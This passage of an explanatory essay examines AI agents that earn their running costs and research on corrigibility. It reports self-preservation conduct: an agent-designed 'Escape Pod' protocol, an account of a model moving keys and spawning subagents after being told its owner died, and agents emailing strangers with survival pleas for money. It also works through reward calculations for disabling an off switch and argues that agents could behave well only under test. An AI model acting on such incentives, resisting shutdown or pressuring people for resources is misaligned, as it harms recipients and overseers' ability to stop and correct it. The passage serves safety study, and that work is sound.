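The researchers stayed closely involved, setting up accounts and repairing faults. In June all six agents were still active, and none was supporting itself. A more dramatic but inaccurate version has spread online. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says that the researchers walked away, five agents ran out of money and shut down, and sami survived by freelancing.

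OpenLife runs on an existing agent platform, OpenClaw, whose standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this prohibition and told each agent that it was "artificial life, living in the real world". They also relabelled its past conversations so that the agent read its own messages under "Self" instead of "Assistant". The share of messages that the agents sent without anyone having written to them in the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply.

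The budget rule had applied before this change, so the threat of running out of money can't by itself explain the increase. Masumori and colleagues think the new prompt plausibly caused much of it, but they made several other changes during the run and can't separate the effects. The agents could also find out about the experiment, and sometimes discussed it, so an agent may write about survival only because it has read that it is artificial life in a study of survival.

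OpenLife has a model review what the agent did and how it turned out, then adds recurring lessons to a file that guides the agent's later decisions. An agent could therefore get better at staying alive even though OpenLife does not retrain the underlying model. Masumori and colleagues leave measuring this to later work.

The agents learned some defensive habits. One of them, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact, and warned each other about a fraudulent marketplace.

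They also designed an Escape Pod protocol, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the other agents agree that its host computer is dead. This is the closest thing to shutdown resistance in the OpenLife record. The agents may have had hardware failures in mind, but the protocol could also restore an agent whose computer a person had switched off.

Masumori and colleagues don't describe any agent actually moving this way. They report seeing no harmful escalation, seizing of resources or attempts to bypass containment, but they don't treat this as a guarantee of safety. They can halt any agent, but they don't report testing how one responds when ordered to stop.

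### iLands

The commercial platform iLands operates on a much larger scale. It launched on 27 July 2026 and lets people create an agent with a name, a personality and a purpose without writing code. The agents run on models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They pay for their activity with tokens, which their users can buy for them or they can earn by selling services. When an agent's tokens run out, it goes to sleep.

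Nature reported on the platform on 25 September. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the report, the founders said it had about 70,000 active agents. The figure on iLands' own site that day was more than 81,000 (Mint, 2026).

Most people who have heard of iLands know it from emails its agents sent them. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance journalist Ernie Smith says he received more than a dozen pitches in three days from agents offering to do his research for about $25. Newmoney's *Όταν η AI γίνεται επιχειρηματίας* repeats Nature's examples of researchers whom agents contacted. The statistician Adrian Barnett turned down an agent's request for data on possibly fraudulent papers because he didn't know where the data would end up. Another agent offered to make a portrait of the AI researcher Toby Walsh for $20, which it said would help it survive.

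Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on AI consciousness, said in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) that he had received about 40 emails in a week, nearly all of which began by mentioning his research. Most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work. He later told Nature that he had received more than 50 in one week.

Some of these emails read like pleas to be kept alive. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture seems to show a child. Yun wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic", because every action used some of its token budget.

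Yun's email describes fairly accurately how iLands works. A model given these rules and a goal of selling something could write it without any wish to survive, since human fundraisers have long known that need attracts money. The email leaves out that an agent without tokens goes to sleep and that its user can buy more. According to Inc. Russia, users still buy about 80 per cent of the agents' tokens. The other 20 per cent may not all come from outside customers, because agents on the platform also trade with each other.

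Kaixin Tang, who founded iLands, apologised to Sebo and told him that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. His co-founder, Lijin Chen, told Nature that she hadn't expected agents to look for research partners and didn't know of any successful collaboration. Both statements may be true. The platform gives each agent a shrinking budget, a way to earn and access to email, so writing to strangers is an obvious thing to try even without instructions.

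Asking for money by email is also cheap. If an email costs an agent one cent in tokens and asks for $20, the agent breaks even when one recipient in 2,000 pays. The other 1,999 lose time, but that loss doesn't reduce the agent's balance. Polyworld's cannibals thrived because of a similar omission, since producing the offspring they ate used none of the parents' energy. iLands has since added an unsubscribe link and is reviewing limits on how often agents can write. The company also relies on the underlying models' own safeguards and on spam filters, but Chen told Nature that it can't guarantee that agents will never behave maliciously, especially if users encourage them.

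Recipients see only a small and unusual part of what happens on iLands. If Sebo's 50 emails came from 50 different agents, they represent fewer than one in a thousand of the 70,000 agents. Strangers don't hear from agents that only work for their users or that go to sleep without writing to anyone. The agents that do write choose a topic to suit the recipient, so a philosopher of AI consciousness is likely to receive messages about an agent's existence, while the same agent might write to a map collector about misprinted maps.

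Other agents work to a financial target set by their operator. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email from an agent that described itself as an autonomous instance of Claude. It had a server, a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It was not allowed to impersonate its operator, forge documents or claim to be human. Its task would end at $10 or at the deadline, so it had no reason to keep running after that. Schneier suspects he received the email because models learn from their training data that he is someone to write to about security problems.

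### An agent told that its owner had died

A programmer using the name Vechen wrote on X that he had told several leading models that their owner had died. OhmyNews reports that one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, then began to act by itself. This account remains unverified.

By Vechen's account, the model spent 15 minutes checking the bank balance and when its AI subscription would expire, and moved encryption keys to outside storage. It then opened a cryptocurrency wallet and created about 40 subordinate agents. They entered online contests for AIs, including one to write a tiny chess program, and won about $5 in 30 hours. Vechen concluded that the model no longer needed humans.

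His setup had already given the agent much of what it needed. He ran the models in Antigravity, a software development platform, and connected them to his own software, which let an agent schedule its own work and rewrite its own code. The agent could look up the bank balance and the subscription date, and the contests were open to AIs. He had also told the models that they needed nobody's permission. OhmyNews stresses that he never instructed them to survive, but a message about a dead owner and an expiring subscription strongly suggests a storyline, which a model could have followed as fiction or as a test.

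The experiment was also a poor test of shutdown resistance, because the model had been told that the person in charge of it was dead and so may have believed it had no operator to defy. Moving the keys to outside storage could have made the agent harder to stop, but it is also an ordinary precaution when an account is about to lapse.

Vechen's attempt to stop the agent matters more, but his account of it is ambiguous. He wrote that he cut its internet access, its Google Cloud connection and the site where it earned money, and "none of it worked". OhmyNews takes this to mean that the agent stopped working, but the English could also mean that his attempts to stop it failed. Only the second reading would suggest that the agent kept going against his wishes, and without logs nobody else can tell which he meant.

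### Being able to pay and being willing to stop

An agent can stop because it runs out of money or because someone switches it off, and earning money protects it only from the first. But if an agent valued running, being able to pay its running costs would give it more reason to care about being switched off.

Suppose that each day an agent has a 4 per cent chance of running out of money and a 1 per cent chance of being switched off by its operator. On average it would run for about 20 days, and disabling the switch would extend this to 25. If it instead earned enough never to run out of money, it would run for an average of 100 days with the switch working, and nothing in this simple model would stop it if the switch were disabled. It would also have money to rent a server somewhere else.

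None of the agents described here has been shown to earn enough to cover its running costs, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a solvent agent would act. An agent that is about to run out of money anyway has little to gain from resisting its operator.

Better records would answer some of the simpler questions. iLands could publish accounts for all its agents, including those that have gone to sleep, and separate tokens bought by users from payments by other agents and outside customers. Conway Research could do the same for automatons and their copies. The full prompts and logs of each agent's last actions before its balance reached zero would show whether agents tend to break their rules when short of money.

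Researchers could separate the effect of the budget from that of the prompt by running many copies of one agent in four groups. Half the copies would have a shrinking balance and half an unlimited one. Within each half, some prompts would include OpenClaw's original clause against self-preservation, and others would include OpenLife's description of the agents as artificial life. If the agents with unlimited money wrote about survival as often as those with shrinking balances, the prompt would be the more likely cause.

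The most useful test would be to order an agent to stop while it still has plenty of money. Researchers could run it in a sealed copy of its usual environment and sign the order, as Biyani and colleagues did, so the agent could check that it was genuine. They would then record whether the agent complied or first moved its money, copied its credentials or rented another server. Repeating the test on an agent with the same tools but an ordinary task and no bills to pay would show whether having to earn its running costs affected the response.

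## Designs that try to keep self-maintenance without shutdown resistance

A useful robot should drive to its charger when its battery runs low and stay put when someone reaches for the off switch. A constant reward for each step alive gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off, because it loses the same future reward whether its battery dies or an operator shuts it down.

An obvious fix is to penalise the agent for tampering with the switch, but the penalty covers only the methods that the designer thought to list. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 and the 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step used earlier, disabling the switch gains the agent 909 points, so a penalty of 1,000 should deter it from using the listed methods. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue that such a penalty merely leads the agent to look for methods that aren't on the list.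 They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

One approach is to build an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or switch it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and builds only agents that are also corrigible. Most designs that aim for some of these properties assume an agent with an ordinary task, and adding a survival reward makes the properties harder to achieve.

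### Hiding the interruption from the learner

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it learns to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend.

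Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions, not as an event in its environment. Whether the agent then learns from the override depends on a single term in its learning rule. An algorithm called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of the return from each action in each state. After a step with reward r, it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards

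r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next state).

The Q-learning target uses the value of the best next action, even if the operator stops the agent from taking it. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually comes next, so an override lowers its estimates for the steps that led to it.

In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can earn 0.9 points on every step by staying in one place, or 1 point by moving back and forth to a second place, where the operator can force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if the operator steps in at least half the time. Sarsa learns to avoid the second place, while Q-learning keeps going there. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run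 it acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible too if it updates on an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to groups of agents, where interrupting one can change what the whole group learns.

The idea in the wiki article *Interruptibility* is roughly to update the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. Labelling the interruption a truncation has the same effect. If the programmer labels a flat battery a termination and an operator's interruption a truncation, a robot rewarded for each step alive gets a strong training signal to avoid flat batteries and none to avoid interruptions, as its designer intends.

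Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two algorithms in a small environment where an agent can disable its own interruption. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal. Its direct route crosses a tile that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing it there for the rest of the episode. It can also take a longer route and step on a button that disables the interruption. A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to use the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored it, as the theory predicts. This result depended on a small code change that made Rainbow learn from the action it was forced to take when interrupted, rather than the one it had proposed.

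A2C's failure is more relevant to language models, because developers commonly train them with policy gradient methods like A2C. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe in this sense. Their proof for Q-learning requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it covers stopping a robot and restarting it later, but not switching it off for good.

In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison point out that an agent with no information about its off switch might still learn to lock a door, because its trials last longer when the operator is outside. They suggest moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to keep earning reward while the operator controls the real machine. An agent rewarded for surviving would then have no reason to resist interruption, as long as nobody ever ended the simulation.

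When an agent is rewarded for surviving, hiding interruptions from the learning process works only for interruptions made through the official switch. The agent still learns from every ending that the programmer labels a termination, such as one caused by a loose cable or an unpaid server bill. If it learns to keep a spare battery in case the power fails, it also becomes harder to shut down by unplugging it. An agent that can read about its own off switch may work out how much reward it would lose by being shut down, even though training never taught it this.

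### Paying the agent for being switched off

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. The threat mainly gives a capable AI a reason to seize the detonator, so he proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

Soares and colleagues study a version with two goals, a normal one, U_N, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction:

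correction = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody does).

Suppose U_N is a survival reward worth 100 points and U_S gives 10 points for a proper shutdown. The correction is 90 points, so the agent expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button, and it won't give up a single point to change the odds of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent still prefers to shut down properly, since that earns 100 points and refusing earns 90.

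The correction has to change with the agent's expected future reward. If the designer fixed it at 40, the agent would gain 50 points by stopping anyone from pressing the button. If the designer fixed it at 90 and the battery then aged until the agent could expect only 20 more points from running, shutdown would earn it 80 points more than running. The agent might then frighten its operator into switching it off. The same danger would apply to the agents in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) that seek shutdown because every other state has a negative reward.

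For an agent that learns by trial and error, this reward equals the number that the learning rule carries forward when the programmer labels shutdown a truncation. Writing the reward into the agent's goal has the advantage that an agent that plans ahead will count it too.

Soares and colleagues found two serious problems with their formula. One is that it gives the agent no reason to make sure the machines and programs it builds can be shut down. For example, an agent might be writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, where a version that halts on command takes a minute longer to write. The agent won't spend the extra minute, however much damage the machines would do after a shutdown, because the correction makes up for any loss in U_S. A survival agent that copies itself would likewise not spend any time or resources on giving its copies an off switch.

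The other problem is that the agent values each plan as though nobody will press the button. In their example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10.

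With a survival reward, the same mistake undermines self-maintenance. Suppose the robot's battery has a 50% chance of failing now, and the robot will earn 100 points if it doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 50 points on average. Recharging removes the risk but lowers the reward by 10 points, so it is worth 90. Rigging the off switch to trigger whenever the battery fails is worth 100 under the formula, so the robot does that and never recharges.

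Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expectation might solve the coin problem. They consider the building-site problem harder to solve, because compensating the agent for shutdown is central to the method. The wiki article *Utility indifference* describes another version, in which the correction grows as the best available shutdown gets worse, but that version is now also considered flawed.

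### Treating shutdown as information

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell make the agent unsure what people want, so that it can learn something from a person's decision to switch it off. In their model, a robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The person knows whether the plan is good, and the robot knows that the person knows.

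Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working.

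The incentive depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, waiting is still worth 5 points. But a robot certain that its plan was worth 10 points would expect only 9 from waiting, so it would do better to disable the switch.

A fixed survival reward brings back this certainty. Suppose staying on earns the robot S extra points, whatever its plan is worth. The robot can learn from the person's decision whether the plan is harmful, but it already knows S. Going ahead is now worth 2 + S. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (10 + S), because the robot collects S only if the person leaves it on. Waiting is better only if S is below 10, the size of the harm the person is there to prevent. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 point per step is worth up to 100 points. With S at 100, going ahead would be worth 102 and waiting 66.

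A designer could avoid this by having the robot treat "stay charged" as evidence of what people want rather than as a reward. The robot would then recharge because people seem to find a charged robot useful, and would take a shutdown as a sign that they no longer do. Silver and Sutton's proposal to adjust the reward using user feedback partly follows this approach, though survival would no longer be a fixed objective.

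Thorstad uses the same reasoning against the claim that capable agents will be hard to shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he argues that an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, which should make many agents want to stop. An agent may also care about the request itself. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it would rather do so than disobey. Both arguments apply only to agents that give weight to people's wishes, and a reward for running time doesn't teach an agent to do that.

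Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty is enough even without a survival reward, because the designers may ask the agent to learn the wrong thing. They imagine an agent that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain about what produces it. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them.

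A more direct way to use people's judgement is to train on it. In *Parenting* (2019), a person chooses between clips of an agent's possible behaviour, and the agent learns from the choices. The experiment used a gridworld much like Leike and colleagues', with a button that removed a 50 per cent risk of interruption. After 50 of these choices, the agent's preferred route never included the button in 100 trials, because the person would never favour a clip in which the agent avoided interruption. But this approach relies on people judging behaviour in advance, which Silver and Sutton want to move away from, and the agent gets no training signal from actions that nobody sees.

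### Targets and short horizons

Another option is to leave the incentive in place but keep it small, which homeostatic reward does by setting a target. By the earlier formula, if shutdown ends the rewards, a robot whose battery is 30 points below its target can lose at most 30 points by being switched off, however long its horizon. If the designer adds 1 point for each step alive, the possible loss rises to 130 points at γ = 0.99 and 1,030 at γ = 0.999. The target still determines when the robot should stop charging, but it no longer limits how much reward the robot can lose by being shut down.

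Unless effort is penalised, an agent with a bounded goal, such as keeping its battery at a set level, can still take endless precautions, which might include precautions against its operator. A robot with a 99 per cent chance of keeping its battery at the right level could raise that to 99.9 per cent with a second charger, and a little further by guarding both. Because the possible gain is small, a modest penalty on effort would make the robot stop early.

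Language models may not keep to targets even when they understand them. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and colleagues gave models long but simple control tasks, such as keeping one or more quantities near set levels or harvesting a resource without exhausting it. The models often behaved sensibly for many steps, but then some began to ignore the targets and others pushed one quantity ever higher while neglecting the rest. Pihlakas and colleagues compare these failures to a runaway optimiser and don't think simple confusion explains them. The tasks had no off switch, and they tested whether models follow a stated target, not how a model trained on homeostatic reward would behave. The results still suggest that writing "keep your balance near $600" in an agent's prompt won't reliably stop it from accumulating more.

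A short horizon limits the incentive in a different way, by making the agent care little about later rewards. The difficulty is that recharging also requires patience. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step of work and nothing while travelling. It has just enough power left to reach a charger k steps away or to work for k more steps, and a full charge would last a very long time. It should go to the charger if the discounted reward from working after the trip exceeds what it could earn before going flat, which works out as

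(γ(1 − p))ᵏ > ½,

where p is the risk of shutdown per step. With p = 0.01, the robot compares the charger and the off switch as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Furthest charger worth a trip | Most steps worth spending to disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 0 |
| 0.99 | 34 steps | 34 |

At γ = 0.9, the robot leaves the switch alone and recharges if the charger is close. At γ = 0.99, it would go as far to disable the switch as to recharge. A designer can therefore choose a horizon long enough for the robot to recharge but too short for it to disable the switch, but only if every kind of maintenance brings its benefit soon. A robot that had to order a replacement part weeks in advance would need a longer horizon, as would the health agent that Silver and Sutton describe.

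The switch also has to be hard enough to reach that the robot leaves it alone. At γ = 0.9, disabling the switch still gains the robot 0.8 points, so the robot would do it if doing so took no time and carried no risk. If the robot were also rewarded for each step alive, it would collect that reward while travelling to the charger or the switch, so it would give up less by making either trip.

### No preference about when to stop

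The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead tries to remove the preference for lasting longer. As Thorstad explains, Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, an agent that prefers what it could do with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, while an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have no preference either way.

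One design would give an agent preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. A trajectory is the whole course of the agent's run up to its shutdown. For example, the agent would prefer good work to bad if it will be shut down after 100 steps either way, but it would have no preference between 100 steps of good work and 50. Thornley and his co-authors define preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random. They argue in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that an agent that meets this condition won't spend resources on making one length more likely than another, and so won't spend them on resisting shutdown.

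Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a training rule to produce this behaviour, called DReST. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row. On each run it can choose how long to last, for instance by pressing a button that delays shutdown. Its reward is

λ^(n − a) × (its score ÷ the best possible score for that length),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length, and a is the number there would have been if it had chosen every length equally often. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. After three long runs and one short one, a perfect long run earns 0.9, because n − a is 3 − 2. A perfect short run earns about 1.11, because n − a is 1 − 2. Repeating the same length costs reward, and the agent can't see which run it is on, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as it can in that time.

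Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the rule on neural networks. The first experiments had used only simpler agents that store what they have learned in a table. The new agents collected coins in gridworlds and could press a button to delay shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing two lengths equally often. An 80–20 split scores 0.72. In new gridworlds, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 and DReST agents scored about 0.75. The DReST agents also collected more of the coins available for the length they chose, 74 per cent compared with 64 to 67 per cent. Agents with the ordinary reward did better in the gridworlds they had trained on, so DReST seems to have helped with generalisation.

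The team also trained four language models on written choices. In one prompt, a model could be shut down after 50,000 time steps, having produced an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000, having produced one scoring 9 or 7. Under POST it should choose randomly between the 5 and the 9. In October 2026 the researchers reported in *Towards shutdownable agents* that the order of the options had partly driven some of their earlier results, and gave new figures from a rerun with the order randomised. Neutrality on unfamiliar tasks was:

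| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

All the models nearly always chose the better piece of work for a given length. A harder test measured whether they would accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened. In one example, a model could write a script that raised its chance of the later shutdown from 35 to 75 per cent but lowered its score by 2 points whenever shutdown came. The script raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score should write it, but one that is neutral about when it is shut down shouldn't. Compared with ordinary training, DReST reduced the share of answers that accepted such losses by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when the benefit was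 small.

This is the most direct evidence that training can weaken an incentive to influence shutdown, and the models had not trained on choices of this kind. But they chose between written options, with no real script to run or task to lose. A reduction of 5 points is also small for a safety measure that has to work nearly every time.

Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes good opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects 100, while a neutral one presses it half the time and averages about 50. The loss has no limit, because the long run could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues know this, and they score usefulness relative to the chosen length because an agent that always chose the longer run would violate POST. They suggest that companies could use DReST in their existing training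 environments and add visible ways for an agent to extend its run. They hope the agent would then work normally wherever it cannot affect the run's length.

A per-step survival reward is the opposite of POST. It gives the same total to all trajectories of the same length and more to longer ones, so it creates preferences only between trajectories of different lengths. DReST would cancel it out by scoring each run against the maximum possible for its length. A 50-step run would score 50 out of 50 and a 100-step run 100 out of 100, so the agent would have nothing to learn except to vary its length. No weighting of the two rewards avoids the conflict, since any survival reward large enough to affect the agent's choices makes it prefer to last longer.

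A robot trained under POST can still maintain itself if only the operator's shutdown counts as the end of a trajectory. If a flat battery also counts, a neutral robot won't go out of its way to recharge, because recharging only makes a longer trajectory more likely. If it doesn't count, a robot with a flat battery is still on its trajectory but can't do anything. Say the operator will switch the robot off at step 100. A robot that goes flat at step 40 does 40 steps of work, while one that takes 5 steps to recharge does 95. The trajectories have the same length, so POST allows the robot to prefer the second, and it has a reason to recharge whenever shutdown is likely to come late enough for recharging to increase the work it gets done. It would be maintaining itself in order to work, like Toda's fungus-eater. Nobody has yet reported testing this combination on a robot.

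### Restricting the agents themselves

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over a long horizon, and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them, rather than depending on any of these designs. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced it. They also think tests are unlikely to reveal this, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Some of Ofria's Avida programs did this without any understanding. Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, is a co-author of the paper.

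The off-switch calculation supports their focus on horizons, because an agent rewarded for each step it stays alive gains more from disabling its switch the further ahead it looks. A ban would also rule out the most capable versions of what Silver and Sutton want to build, along with the benefits and safety advantages they expect from agents that keep adapting.

Thorstad's criticisms apply to the premise of the ban. He thinks the leading arguments that agents will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake rest on assumptions that nobody has properly defended, and he warns against sacrificing a lot of performance to solve a problem that may be smaller than it looks. Giving up a whole class of agents would be a far greater loss than the lost coins he objects to in DReST. Cohen and colleagues could answer that if tests can't reveal the danger, waiting for better evidence means waiting until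 someone has built the agent.

DReST is a middle course in which companies keep building long-running agents but train them differently. The same concern about testing applies. An agent might choose its shutdown time at random in training only because training rewards it, and a capable agent could behave differently once it had something to gain.

A rule about long-horizon agents would also need a way to identify an agent's horizon. For a reinforcement learning agent, a regulator could check the discount factor and the length of the training episodes. Conway Research's automatons have no such settings. They rent language models that other companies trained, and their long-term goal comes from a prompt, a wallet and a loop that runs until the money is gone. Controls on building powerful models would affect which models an automaton could rent, but they wouldn't stop someone from telling an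 existing model to stay alive.
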